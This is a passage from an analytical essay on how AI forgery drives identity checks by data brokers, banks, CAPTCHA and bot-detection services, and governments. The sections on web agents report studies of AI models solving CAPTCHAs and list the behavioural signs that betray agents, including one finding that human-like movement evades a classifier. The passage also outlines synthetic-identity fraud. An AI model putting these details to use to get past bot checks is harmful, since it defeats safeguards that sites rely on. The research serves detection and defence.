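Many answers to forgery don't involve records, and the simplest is to meet people in person. Adler and colleagues base their proposal partly on the fact that AI can't pass as a person offline. A forged card may still fool a clerk, but a fraudster who wants fifty accounts has to send someone to the counter fifty times. In-person checks therefore help most against mass fraud, but they require staff, premises and customers' time, and a bank that runs on an app may have no counter.

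Calling a person back on their usual number works when the two sides already know each other. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong authorised large transfers after a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues, whom fraudsters had faked using public video and voice recordings. Ferrara points out that the company's controls failed because staff treated familiar faces and voices as proof. A call to a colleague's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud without collecting new data about anyone. Call-backs can't help with a stranger who has no usual number.

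A digital signature can show where a file came from. If a bank digitally signed its statements, a lender could detect any later edit, including the altered account numbers that loan reviewers missed in Ren and colleagues' test. But the signature authenticates only the file, and a lender still has to decide what to do about honest applicants whose banks don't sign. Ferrara doubts that watermarks in AI images can fill the gap, since people can remove them or use generators that don't add them.

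Some measures limit the damage instead of identifying anyone. The European regulation would make banks compare the payee's name with the account number on every transfer and let customers cap their own payments. If a customer raised the cap by phone or app, the new limit would take effect only after four hours by default, so a fraudster who talked the customer into raising it couldn't empty the account at once. A website can charge a small fee per account, which makes a thousand accounts cost a thousand times as much as one, though Adler and colleagues warn that payment barriers can shut people out.

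### When the new evidence becomes surveillance

Cheaper forgery gives verifiers a reason to want new evidence. How much they need depends on how far their old checks have weakened and how much a fraud costs them, but that need doesn't determine which kind of evidence they will choose. In the example, a signed chip would more than meet the need, and a cryptographic credential might too. Verifiers are likely to use records and profiles where such proofs are awkward or many customers lack them. If 85% of customers could use a chip easily, the bank would need records mainly for the other 15%.

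What happens to the data afterwards matters as much. A bank that looks up a credit file and keeps only the word "matched" learns little about the customer, although its fee helps to pay for the file. It learns far more if it stores the details and consults them again, or if it monitors how the customer types for as long as the account is open. The European regulation would make banks monitor payments continuously, but they would have to delete the data within five years of a customer's departure and couldn't share a customer's behavioural profile with other banks. If those limits hold, the result is closer to a fraud check than to a general file on a person's life. If banks or lawmakers later loosen them, the same data could be used for lending, marketing or policing without being collected again.

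## Checking identity against commercial records

A verifier that wants evidence the applicant does not control can buy it from a data broker, a company that compiles and sells records about people who are not its customers. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, one of the largest in the United States, describes a record check in detail in its client guides.

### How a record check works

Suppose a woman in Ohio applies online for a credit card. The bank sends the broker her name, address, date of birth, phone number and Social Security number, a nine-digit number the US government issues for taxes and pensions and lenders use to tell people apart. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Understand InstantID Reports* explains what InstantID, the company's basic check, does next.

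Software compares her name, address and Social Security number with its records, then her name, address and phone number, and gives each comparison a code from 0 to 12. A 12 means the records contain all the details together, and a 1 means the number she gave belongs to a different name at a different address. The software then calculates an index from these codes and a list of warning signs. An index of 0 means it verified nothing, and 50 means it verified her full name, address, phone number and Social Security number.

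The matching tolerates small mistakes. If she types "789 Example St", the software can match her to 7889 Example St, Apartment A. LexisNexis Risk Solutions reports in *Accelerate customer acquisition with instant identity verification* (2022) that 2.5% of the records its clients submit have mistyped last names.

The bank gets back more information than it sent. The report can include up to three other addresses with the dates of mail activity there, up to two other last names linked to her Social Security number, and the state that issued the number. A bank that only wanted to confirm her address may also learn where she used to live and that she has probably been married.

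A high index doesn't show that the applicant is honest. LexisNexis Risk Solutions warns clients that it measures whether the details appear together in the records, not the likelihood of identity theft. A thief who copied all of them correctly would also score 50. The company sells a separate fraud score, which it describes in *Combat Identity Fraud with Confidence from Account Opening to Portfolio Management* (2025). That score also uses the applicant's email and internet addresses, runs from 001 to 998, and comes with up to six reasons. The brochure's example applicant has a bad score of 890, for reasons that include how recently the email address first appeared and how far the internet address is from the applicant's home.

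### What brokers hold

LexisNexis' *Identity Fraud Assistance* lists sources for verifying a person's identity, including credit agencies, utility companies, the postal service, property and vehicle records, and driving, pilot and sport licences. The company's fraud score also draws on records of relatives, associates and crimes, and on a shared pool of more than 24 billion applications that banks, retailers and other firms have reported.

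The companies' record totals are hard to interpret because one address reported by ten lenders may count ten times. LexisNexis Risk Solutions said in 2022 that InstantID drew on 83 billion records, and in 2025 that its fraud score drew on 65 billion. Its rival TransUnion advertises more than 100 billion records, including 4 billion phone records. The number of people covered is more informative. In *Verify identities with pinpoint precision* (2025), LexisNexis claims to cover 290 million people, including almost every American adult. The country has only about 270 million adults, so the figure presumably includes some people who have died or moved away.

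Researchers on the Sister Study, which follows American women whose sisters had breast cancer, used a data broker's records to find out where participants had lived before they joined. *Accuracy of LexisNexis-derived retrospective address histories in the Sister Study cohort* reports that the records supplied histories for 93.5% of participants, with a median of 25 extra years. Among participants whose histories the researchers could check, they confirmed 95% of the address locations and 82% of the time spent at them. These women were mostly middle-aged or older, so the typical adult's record will be shorter. Even so, a broker can reconstruct decades of a person's addresses with fair accuracy, even if the person has never dealt with it.

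Checks also create new records. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Understand Identity Report* explains that the company counts the searches its clients have run on each person in the past day, week, month and year, and treats an "excessive" number as a serious warning sign. Each check on the woman in Ohio therefore adds to her file.

### Synthetic identities, and why old records help

A synthetic identity is an invented person with some real details. Typically a fraudster takes a genuine Social Security number, often a child's, and pairs it with a made-up name and birth date. A lender will probably refuse the first application, but the application can prompt a credit agency to open a file. The fraudster then borrows small sums and repays them until lenders offer more. Finally the fraudster buys expensive goods on credit and disappears, or "busts out", as the Federal Reserve (2019), the US central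 bank, describes it. Lenders have nobody to pursue, and the child may not find out for years.

The first digits of a Social Security number used to show where the government had issued it, so a number from Maine looked odd on an applicant who had supposedly grown up in Texas. The government began assigning numbers at random in 2011, and Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Highlights Growing Dangers of Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports that the Federal Reserve counted this change among the causes of the growth in synthetic identity fraud.

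A fraudster can't easily give an invented person a long history, because phone contracts and car registrations are hard to backdate. It also matters whether the records come from independent sources, since several records may have a single origin. Suppose one source confirms 90% of genuine applicants and 9% of synthetic ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Passing a second, equally good source that collects its data separately raises the ratio to 100. If the second source copies the first, the ratio stays at 10, however many copies the broker holds.

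Brokers build both ideas into their products. LexisNexis calls an identity "established" when various sources have confirmed it over a long period, and "possibly emerging" when it has too little data. It treats a Social Security number issued within the past three years, or after the holder turned five, as a serious warning sign. In Canada, TransUnion offers a method that looks for two independent sources and can require 6 or 36 months of credit history. The Federal Reserve advises looking for connections between applicants, such as several identities with the same phone number or many applications from one internet address.

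A patient fraudster can still get through. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* discusses "sleeper" synthetics, identities that a fraudster keeps in good standing for a long time before exploiting them. AI agents could reduce the labour of maintaining hundreds of sleepers at once, but the accounts would still have to age.

The checks also flag real people. Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data* reports that 14.4% of the identities TransUnion's model suspects belong to real people, who then face extra checks. Recent immigrants legitimately have new Social Security numbers, and young adults may score 0 on InstantID because no source has reported on them.

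### What the US standard demands

NIST's identity-proofing guidelines, SP 800-63A-4, show which of these checks government specialists consider necessary. Temoshok and colleagues published the final version in July 2025, after drafts in 2022 and 2024. Private firms may choose to follow it.

A service that checks identities for a federal agency must validate an applicant's core attributes, such as name and date of birth, against "authoritative or credible sources". A credible source can be an organisation outside government that gathers details from several places and checks them for consistency, a description that broadly fits data brokers. The service must also run a fraud management programme, confirm that the applicant isn't dead, look for suspicious internet connections and analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery.

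NIST recommends but does not require most of the checks that need more data about a person's phone and habits. These include device fingerprinting, checking the age of the phone account, and looking for a recent SIM swap, in which a thief gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. Others check whether the postal address is a known virtual post box, whether activity is unusual, and whether anyone has reported fraud involving the same details.

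A service must assess the privacy risks of any fraud check before adopting it. It must also process only the personal data it needs, but fighting fraud is one of the permitted purposes. This makes the limit loose, since almost any extra data might help catch another fraudster.

Comparing this text with the 2017 edition, by Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, helps to separate what came with deepfakes from what was already there.

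| Check | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing details with outside records | Required | Required |
| Confirming that the applicant is alive | Recommended | Required |
| Examining the device and location | Recommended | Recommended |
| Recent SIM swap and age of phone account | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| Analysing images and video for forgery | Not mentioned | Required |
| Assessing the privacy risks of fraud checks | Required | Required, before adoption |
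| Asking questions about the applicant's past | Allowed within limits | Only as an extra fraud check |

The requirements that respond most clearly to AI are image and video analysis and the controls against injection attacks, neither of which needs a record of anyone's life. The SIM-swap check is new to this volume, but NIST had already advised looking for SIM changes before texting someone a code in its 2017 companion volume on logins. NIST explains in *Threats and Security Considerations* that it doesn't treat AI as a "discrete threat type" because its controls address attacks that people can carry out with or without AI. For instance, a death-records check stops a fraudster who uses a dead person's details, whether or not he forged the licence with AI.

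Deepfakes seem to have changed how NIST wants services to inspect pictures much more than which records it wants them to consult. The standard doesn't show what banks do, though, and a bank that finds picture checks unreliable may rely on records more than NIST asks.

### When impostors have the same records

In knowledge-based verification, a website quizzed applicants on details from brokers' records, such as which of four streets they had lived on or how much they paid each month for a car, on the assumption that only the real person would know the answers. In 2015 thieves used personal data obtained elsewhere to answer such questions on the website of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, and downloaded other people's tax records. The agency first estimated that they had got into about 100,000 accounts, and later raised the figure to more than 700,000. In 2017 hackers stole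 the details of about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the credit agencies whose files supplied such questions.

NIST's 2017 edition barred questions whose answers were for sale on the black market, a rule that became hard to follow. The 2025 edition no longer lets services verify identity by asking such questions, though they may still ask them as an additional fraud check. LexisNexis Risk Solutions still suggests its own question-and-answer product as a follow-up when a record check leaves doubts.

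The ordinary record check has the same weakness, but it is harder to see because nobody asks the applicant anything. In the earlier example, the bank with a record check accepted about one fraud per 1,000 applicants if one forger in ten used a stolen identity. If breaches raised that share to one in two, about 51% of forgers would match the records. The check's likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.8, and roughly one accepted applicant in 245 would be a fraud. Without a record check the figure is one in 140, so the check would then add little protection.

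Any further data that the bank asks for also has to sit somewhere, and criminals have found several ways into brokers' stores:

- **Buying access.** KrebsOnSecurity (2013), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on Hieu Minh Ngo, whose websites sold packages of names, Social Security numbers and birth dates to identity thieves. Some of the data came from a company that the credit agency Experian owned.
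- **Taking over a client's account.** In 2023 a bot on the messaging app Telegram sold background reports on Americans for $8 to $40 each. Its operators got them through hacked accounts at the broker USinfoSearch.
- **Stealing from the broker.** SecurityWeek's *364,000 Impacted by Data Breach at LexisNexis Risk Solutions* reports a theft on 25 December 2024 that the company learned of only on 1 April 2025. The Record's *LexisNexis Risk Solutions says 364,000 impacted by breach involving GitHub data* adds that an unknown outsider told the company about it.

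The largest recent case involved IDScan, a Louisiana company that scans and checks driving licences for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. At the end of August 2026 a website called Nexus began selling scans of what it said were more than 153 million licences from the United States and Canada, along with at least 579,000 medical cards. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) traced the scans to IDScan by comparing their time stamps with people's travel records. Krebs found ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet scans of his own licence on Nexus, dated the day he rented a car in June 2025.

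The size of the theft is still uncertain. Whittaker (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that IDScan gave a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people and said the hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026. The company didn't explain how it reached that estimate. Krebs ran a blank search on Nexus and got about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, which fits the sellers' much larger claim. Some people may appear many times, but repeat visits would have to be very common to explain the tenfold gap.

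IDScan's own dates also show that it kept data for a long time. If the hackers got in on 1 April 2026, Krebs's licence was still on its servers at least nine months after a car rental that took a few minutes. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Krebs has since found more than two dozen verification companies that store scanned documents, often by default. Businesses that hire these companies often have to pay extra to prevent this.

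Stolen scans are useful to a forger with AI tools because image generators alter a genuine layout much better than they invent one. A thief with a scan of a real licence can replace only the portrait and keep the name and number, which will match the broker's records. NIST gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person on a stolen licence. Checks against forgery can end up supplying forgers with material, although a stolen scan of a passport still wouldn't contain the signed data on its chip.

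### AI forgery or older fraud

Brokers now present AI as a reason to buy their products. LexisNexis Risk Solutions tells clients that generative AI is "fueling a surge in identity fraud" and supports this with a forecast that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. That forecast covers all cybercrime, and the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures published it in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't measure the effect of generative AI. LexisNexis also cites a 500% rise in synthetic identities between 2020 and 2023, a period that was mostly over before convincing AI forgeries were easy to make.

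Other evidence points to older causes. The Federal Reserve started a campaign against synthetic identity fraud in late 2018 because it already saw the problem growing. TransUnion launched its model for detecting synthetic identities in 2021. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico, in *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*, reports that the FBI began investigating VerifTools, a seller of counterfeit licences and passports, in August 2022.

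The law was an even earlier influence. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, led to rules that make banks verify new customers' identities. In 2022, LexisNexis was still selling InstantID as a way to comply with Section 326. Brochures are weak evidence of how much fraud there is but decent evidence of why clients buy, since the company has to appeal to needs its clients recognise.

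This history shows that AI forgery didn't create the market, though AI may have sped up its growth since 2023. Official figures on how many identity checks brokers sell would help settle this, but there seem to be none. The FBI's low count of AI-related crime in 2025 makes a large effect less likely, though banks may buy protection against a threat before it reaches them. AI probably accounts for little of the market's present size and for an unknown, probably modest, part of its recent growth.

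The market would probably keep growing without AI, because sharing data improves the product. According to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, clients who report frauds back to its shared pool can catch 40% more fraud than those who don't. The figure comes from the company's own analysis of credit card applications, but it is plausible that banks have a reason to send the broker more information about their customers in order to get better scores.

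## Profiling devices and behaviour to tell people from software

Commercial records help only a verifier that knows an applicant's name, and most websites never ask for one. A forum or ticket shop that wants to keep software out has to judge visitors by their browsers and behaviour. For years the main tool was the CAPTCHA, which worked only as long as people were better than software at solving the puzzles.

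### Why puzzles stopped working

Software has closed much of that gap. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested AI agents on 20 kinds of interactive puzzle, and even the best scored 53.3 percentage points below people. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models ten kinds of puzzle that required them to operate the page themselves, for instance by dragging a slider into place or clicking icons in the right order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, and the five strongest models copied distorted text correctly almost every time. The two studies used different puzzles, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a 90% success rate is far too high for a test meant to stop software.

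Opus did worse under harder conditions, solving 79% of the puzzles on cluttered pages and 62% of the more difficult versions. Song and colleagues then required the recorded clicks and drags to look like a real attempt at the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle that supported this rule, Opus fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 45%. Stronger models have come out since.

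A 24% success rate may be enough for an attacker, who would need about four tries per solved puzzle on average. A site can prevent this by counting failures, but then it has to recognise returning visitors. Designers can also build puzzles around tasks that are still hard for software. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists exact counting, continuous geometry and steps that must happen in order. But such puzzles also take people longer, and some customers will leave.

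The rule that reduced the models' performance most judged visitors by how they moved, regardless of their answers. Commercial systems had started judging movement long before, and many no longer show a puzzle.

### From signal to score

The best-known system is Google's reCAPTCHA. Its first version made visitors type distorted words. According to Google's *reCAPTCHA Enterprise*, the second version also used many other signals, and the third dropped the puzzle and calculated a risk score in the background. Google (2018) presented the third version as a smoother experience for users. It came out four years before ChatGPT, so Google can't have built it in response to AI agents.

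Detection companies look at browser traits, mouse movements, typing rhythm, scrolling, internet addresses and what they know from earlier visits. When someone logs in to an online shop that uses reCAPTCHA, for example, Google's script runs on the login page. When the user presses the button, the script produces a token, a short code that represents that one interaction. The shop's server sends the token to Google, and can also send the user's internet address and a description of their browser.

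Google replies with a score between 0.0 (probably fraudulent) and 1.0 (probably legitimate). Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists reasons that may accompany the score. The interaction may match the behaviour of an automated agent, come from a suspicious environment, or differ from the site's usual pattern, or the visitor's network may be sending too much traffic. The site then decides what to do. Google suggests asking for an emailed code or a second login step when the score is low, and advises sites to act in the background instead of blocking people.

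Some of this information outlasts the visit:

- **A cookie.** Google's script stores a small file called _GRECAPTCHA in the browser for its risk analysis.
- **The reputation of the internet address.** Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that people may be refused because they share a network with a bot, or because their provider has given them an address that someone else recently misused.
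- **A model of the site.** reCAPTCHA learns from each site's real traffic, so its scores may be off for the first seven days. Sites can also tell Google which of its assessments were right.
- **A history of the account.** This part is optional. As Google's *Protect your users’ accounts with reCAPTCHA Enterprise’s account defender* explains, the shop sends the same scrambled code for a customer with each login, sign-up, payment or search.

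The account history is the most personal of these. The scrambled code hides the man's name from Google, and only the shop can match the code to his name. But Google can still learn what he normally does there and which devices he uses. Google Cloud can then tell the shop that a login matches his trusted profile, that it looks suspicious, or that his account is related to many others.

The legal status of this data changed on 2 April 2026. Google now processes it on behalf of the websites and no longer decides for itself how to use it. It promises to use the data only to provide the service and keep it effective against new threats. That still seems to let Google use an attack on one site to learn how to protect another, which is much of what it sells. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, says that Google's fraud data protects more than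 14 million domains and that the product tracks risk from registration to payment.

### What gives an AI agent away

Zhen, who manages the product at Google, presents it as a response to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to operate a website for someone. Many agents work in an ordinary browser, so they don't look like the crude bots that older detectors catch.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026) compared such agents with people in a controlled experiment. The researchers built a website that recorded every keystroke, scroll and mouse movement, and gave each visitor a separate copy so that they always knew which visitor they were recording. Seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use, each made 1,000 visits. They booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their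 own computers.

The researchers then trained software to identify each visitor as a person or one of the seven agents. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that were right with the share of each type of visitor it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence used | F1 on tasks seen in training | F1 on a task not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
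| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested, since these don't depend on the task |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser traits did poorly because several agents shared them. On the same Mac, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas browser produced identical fingerprints. None of the students shared a fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that this never happens. An agent that works in its owner's browser on the owner's laptop will probably have much the same fingerprint as the owner.

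Behaviour distinguished the agents from the students much better. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the page. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet pasted text where a person would type. ChatGPT Agent sometimes pasted with Ctrl+V while its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, typed its text, but with only about 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. The students typed more slowly and much less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

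The drop on unfamiliar tasks suggests that a detector would fall short of its near-perfect scores on a real website whose layout it wasn't trained on, though adding browser traits recovers most of the loss. The software needed about a minute of activity to do its best with both behaviour and browser traits, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. A site that relies on behaviour therefore has to record people for a while before it can tell them from software.

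Wang and colleagues also tried the free bot controls of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Their own software had identified all seven agents. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus announces itself, and the other six finished their tasks. The comparison favors the researchers' software, which they had trained on those same seven agents. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target programs that collect web pages in bulk, and the researchers didn't test its paid products. Still, a small website relying on the free controls would have let most of these agents through.

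In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues in Munich (July 2026) trained four detectors to tell humans from bots, using recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and simulated bot traffic. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three detectors labelled 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of these sessions human, and the fourth classified them all as bots.

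When the researchers added a third category for AI agents and trained on examples of them, the detectors classified every agent session in the tests correctly. The researchers argue that a detector with only two categories can't represent a web with three kinds of visitor, which is true if a site wants to treat agents differently from other bots. But they acknowledge that a two-category detector would catch agents if it were trained on examples of agents labelled as bots. So the original detectors may have failed mainly because their training data contained no agents.

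The signal came mostly from Playwright, a common browser automation tool that Claude used to control the browser, and had little to do with AI. People make many tiny mouse movements and their clicks vary in length, while Playwright produces few or no movements and clicks of about the same length. The rate of mouse events and the variation in click length were enough to catch every agent session. The detector still caught all 524 sessions in which the researchers replayed recorded human mouse movements through Playwright.

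Choudhary and colleagues conclude that they had mostly built a detector of automation software. An agent that sends its clicks through the computer's operating system would probably get past it. They tested only one AI model and one automation tool. Their human recordings came from a different activity than the agents' tasks, although agents remained just as easy to detect without the measurements that depended on typing and scrolling.

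### How long the signals will last

Both studies caught agents that had left obvious traces. Wang and colleagues found that the seven agents, as sold, had no active measures to avoid detection. Their makers had little reason to add any, since a customer who wants a flight booked doesn't care how the pointer moves, but a fraudster does. In November 2026, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that Wang and colleagues' classifier mistook agents with generated human-like movement for people, though the timing between the agents' actions still differed from people's.

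The same may happen on phones. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) is a benchmark for how closely AI agents' use of apps resembles people's. It compares agents with young, middle-aged and elderly users in 21 apps, on 24 measurements such as the speed and curve of a swipe. The benchmark helps detectors, but anyone can also use it to train agents to look more human.

If imitation keeps improving, a check for human-like movement will pass agents nearly as often as people, and its likelihood ratio will fall towards 1, as happened to the bank's document check in the earlier example. Developers can add new signals to the check, such as the pauses between actions, but agents can learn to copy those too. Imitating a particular person is much harder, because an agent that types like people in general doesn't match one customer's typing, the phone she has used for two years or the times she usually shops.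 Companies that run these checks therefore have a reason to collect longer histories and tie them to individuals.

Google's account histories already make this possible. Google Cloud's *Detect and prevent account-related fraudulent activities on websites* describes a product, so it shows what websites can do, not how many do it. Such histories also help against thieves with stolen passwords, a problem much older than AI agents. Sites would therefore want them even without AI, though AI strengthens the case for keeping them.

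Sites have less need to profile agents that identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, an agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a site can tell which service it comes from without studying its behaviour. Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that don't take part. Many sites will also want to admit some agents, especially those that act for a verified person, so detecting that a visitor is software won't be enough to decide whether to let it in. Zhen says that Google's system can apply different rules to different agents and levels of risk.

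### Continuous checking after login

At sign-up, a bank compares a stranger with a document and other people's records, but after login it can compare a customer with her past activity. Suppose a thief logs in with her password from his own laptop. The device is new to the bank, he types differently, and he goes straight to the payments page and adds a payee she has never paid. Each of these can raise the risk score, and the bank can ask for a selfie or a code before the money leaves.

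According to their privacy notices, ANZ and Revolut already record how customers type, scroll or swipe. hCaptcha, a rival of reCAPTCHA, sells a service that calculates risk at login and again when the user does something sensitive in the same session. Clients can scramble usernames and phone numbers before sending them, so hCaptcha can score an account without knowing whose it is, though the client still knows.

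A bank can't block every session that looks odd, because thieves are rare and most of the blocked sessions would be genuine. Suppose 100 of a million logins are by thieves, and the bank's software flags 90 of these and 1% of the genuine logins. It will flag about 10,000 genuine logins along with the 90 thefts, so only about one flag in 112 is a real theft. This is why a high score usually leads to another check. It also gives banks a reason to collect more personal data, since a more detailed picture of each customer should reduce false alarms.

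Unlike the check at sign-up, continuous checking requires the bank to keep an up-to-date record of each customer's past behaviour to compare with her current behaviour. The bank therefore collects data from every customer, including the great majority whom no thief ever targets. The law may limit how long the bank keeps the record and what else it does with it.

Continuous checking can't replace the sign-up check either, since a new applicant has no past with the bank. If a fraudster opens an account with a forged passport, the bank learns his typing, and he will match that profile from then on. The method is also weak when a caller with a cloned voice persuades the real customer to make a payment, because the phone and the typing are hers. The bank then has to notice that the payment itself is unusual, as the EU's planned payment rules would require.

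### Letting the device vouch

Device attestation needs much less information about behaviour. The maker of a phone or browser vouches that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the main software. Typically the maker puts a secret key in a protected chip. To check a phone, a website or app sends it a random number, which the phone signs with the key. The website or app then checks the signature, often with the maker's help. A fraudster can't reuse an old signature because the number is different each time, and a program that only pretends to be a phone has no valid key.

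With attestation, the website doesn't have to collect data on how the device's owner types or which sites he has visited. Attestation also helps banks against injection attacks, many of which depend on an emulated phone or altered software.

Google's newest challenge also relies on a phone. When Google's software suspects fraud by an agent, a website can show a QR code for the visitor to scan. heise's *Instead of picture puzzles* says the code replaces the image puzzles that AI can now solve. PrivacySavvy's *Google’s New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users* reports that an Android phone passes only if it is running Google Play Services, a package of Google background software. Some people remove that package because they don't want Google to collect their data, and they could fail the challenge as a result.

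This gives a few companies a lot of power. Apple and Google supply the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, so they can decide which devices count as genuine. Google also sells the risk score that triggers the QR code, and has developed a browsing agent, Project Mariner, which competes with the agents its software detects. Google may never use this power against rival phones or agents, but neither a website that adopts the challenge nor a person whose phone fails it can easily overrule the result.

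Attestation also proves the wrong thing for many purposes, because a genuine phone can run an AI agent and a fraudster can buy genuine phones. Zhen says that the QR code should make automated fraud "economically unviable". That makes it a test of resources, and Douceur showed that an attacker can pass such tests by spending more. If a $100 phone can pass 200 checks a day for a year, each check costs the fraudster about a seventh of a cent. A website could raise that cost considerably by allowing each phone only a few accounts. But some people own several phones and some families share one, so the number of phones is only a rough guide to the number of people. The website would also have to recognise each returning phone, which would bring back some of the tracking that attestation was meant to avoid, unless cryptography could count phones without identifying them.

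## Government identity checks, and whether forgery is their cause

Since 2023, several governments have required identity checks on parts of the internet that used to ask only for an email address, instead of letting websites decide how to check their visitors. If these laws were a response to AI forgery, they would be strong evidence that forgery pushes whole societies, and not just banks, toward identity checks.

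### Age checks

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, reports that a ban on social media accounts for under-16s will start on 26 May 2027, cover most large platforms and require "highly-effective age checks".

In October 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, defined what that phrase means at 16. According to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), Ofcom accepts seven methods for proving that someone is 18 but only four for 16. The four are matching a face to a photo ID, digital identity services, checks based on banking information, and software that estimates age from a face. Some adult methods can't work at 16 because, like a credit card, they show only that someone is at least 18. Photo ID is either the method itself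 or the fallback in all four. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *UK social media ban* that many adults will have to go through the checks too, because a platform can't identify children without checking some adults.

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts became law in November 2024 and took effect in December 2025. The law requires platforms only to take "reasonable steps" to enforce it, and the steps they have taken have been small. Stanciuc's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (2026) describes a test in which people who had helped design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16. Nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

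Australia's regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 before and after the law took effect. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, but 81.5% had still used one in the previous four weeks. Courts were due to hear challenges to the law in November 2026.

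In the United States, the states have led on age checks. Louisiana's law, in force since January 2023, requires websites with a large share of pornography to check visitors' ages. More than twenty states have since passed similar laws, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's in June 2025. Lawsuits are adding pressure too. In August 2026 a judge in New Mexico labelled social media a public nuisance. McConvey (2026), in *New Mexico ruling puts Meta on collision course with age assurance*, treats the ruling as a possible blueprint for regulators elsewhere.

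The European Union has no common age limit for social media yet. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report October 2026* (2026), France banned social media for under-15s, but its Constitutional Court overturned the ban. The government has announced a new law. The EU's KIDS Act, which would restrict children's access to social media, was still a proposal in Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report December 2026* (2026).

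### National identity schemes

China's scheme reaches furthest. In July 2024 the police ministry and the internet regulator proposed a national network identity, which Adler and colleagues cited as a system for tying online activity to people's legal identities. The rules took effect in July 2025. A person gives a government app an identity document and a face scan, and gets a code and a digital certificate for signing in to other companies' services. Those companies see the code instead of a name and identity number. The state may learn more, because one authority could see which services each person signs in to. Joining is voluntary, but older laws already require Chinese platforms to verify their users' identities.

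India's Aadhaar is the largest scheme of this kind. Since 2010 it has given more than a billion residents a number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face, which they use to collect welfare payments and open bank accounts.

Britain, by contrast, abandoned its plan for a digital ID. Keir Starmer's government announced the ID in September 2025, and everyone starting a job would have needed it to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, the second-largest on record according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Ministers first dropped the compulsory part. In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped the rest, which would have cost an estimated £1.8 billion over three years.

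Right-to-work checks will stay mandatory, and employers can already do them digitally, according to a statement for Burnham quoted in New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) counts 275 private firms that sell these and similar checks. Burt's *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (2026) reports that certified private verification is close to becoming mandatory. Britain may end up with compulsory identity checks but no state identity to show, which would leave more of the data with companies.

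### Looking for forgery among the causes

A government that adopted identity checks because of AI forgery would probably have said so, and its plan would probably date from after 2022, when good image generators and ChatGPT reached the public. It would probably also have tightened its rules after forgers beat the earlier ones.

None of these tests is conclusive, because governments don't always give their real reasons and an old plan can gain new support. But a minister who wants an identity scheme has a strong incentive to mention deepfakes, since they worry voters and are a hard reason to argue against. A minister's failure to mention them is therefore stronger evidence about motive than a mention would be.

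| Measure | Main stated reason | AI forgery among the reasons? | Idea older than 2022? | Tightened after forgery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK age checks for pornography | Child safety | No | Yes, a 2017 law tried it | No sign |
| UK under-16 social media ban | Child safety | No sign | Partly, as age checks are older | No sign |
| Australia's minimum age | Child safety | No | Partly, as age checks are older | No sign |
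| US state age-check laws | Child safety | No | Yes, Congress tried in 1998 | No sign |
| EU limits on children's social media | Child safety | No sign | Partly, France passed a pornography law in 2020 | No sign |
| China's network identity | Protecting personal data | No | Yes, real-name rules date from 2012 | Partly, a 2023 rule covers deepfake tools |
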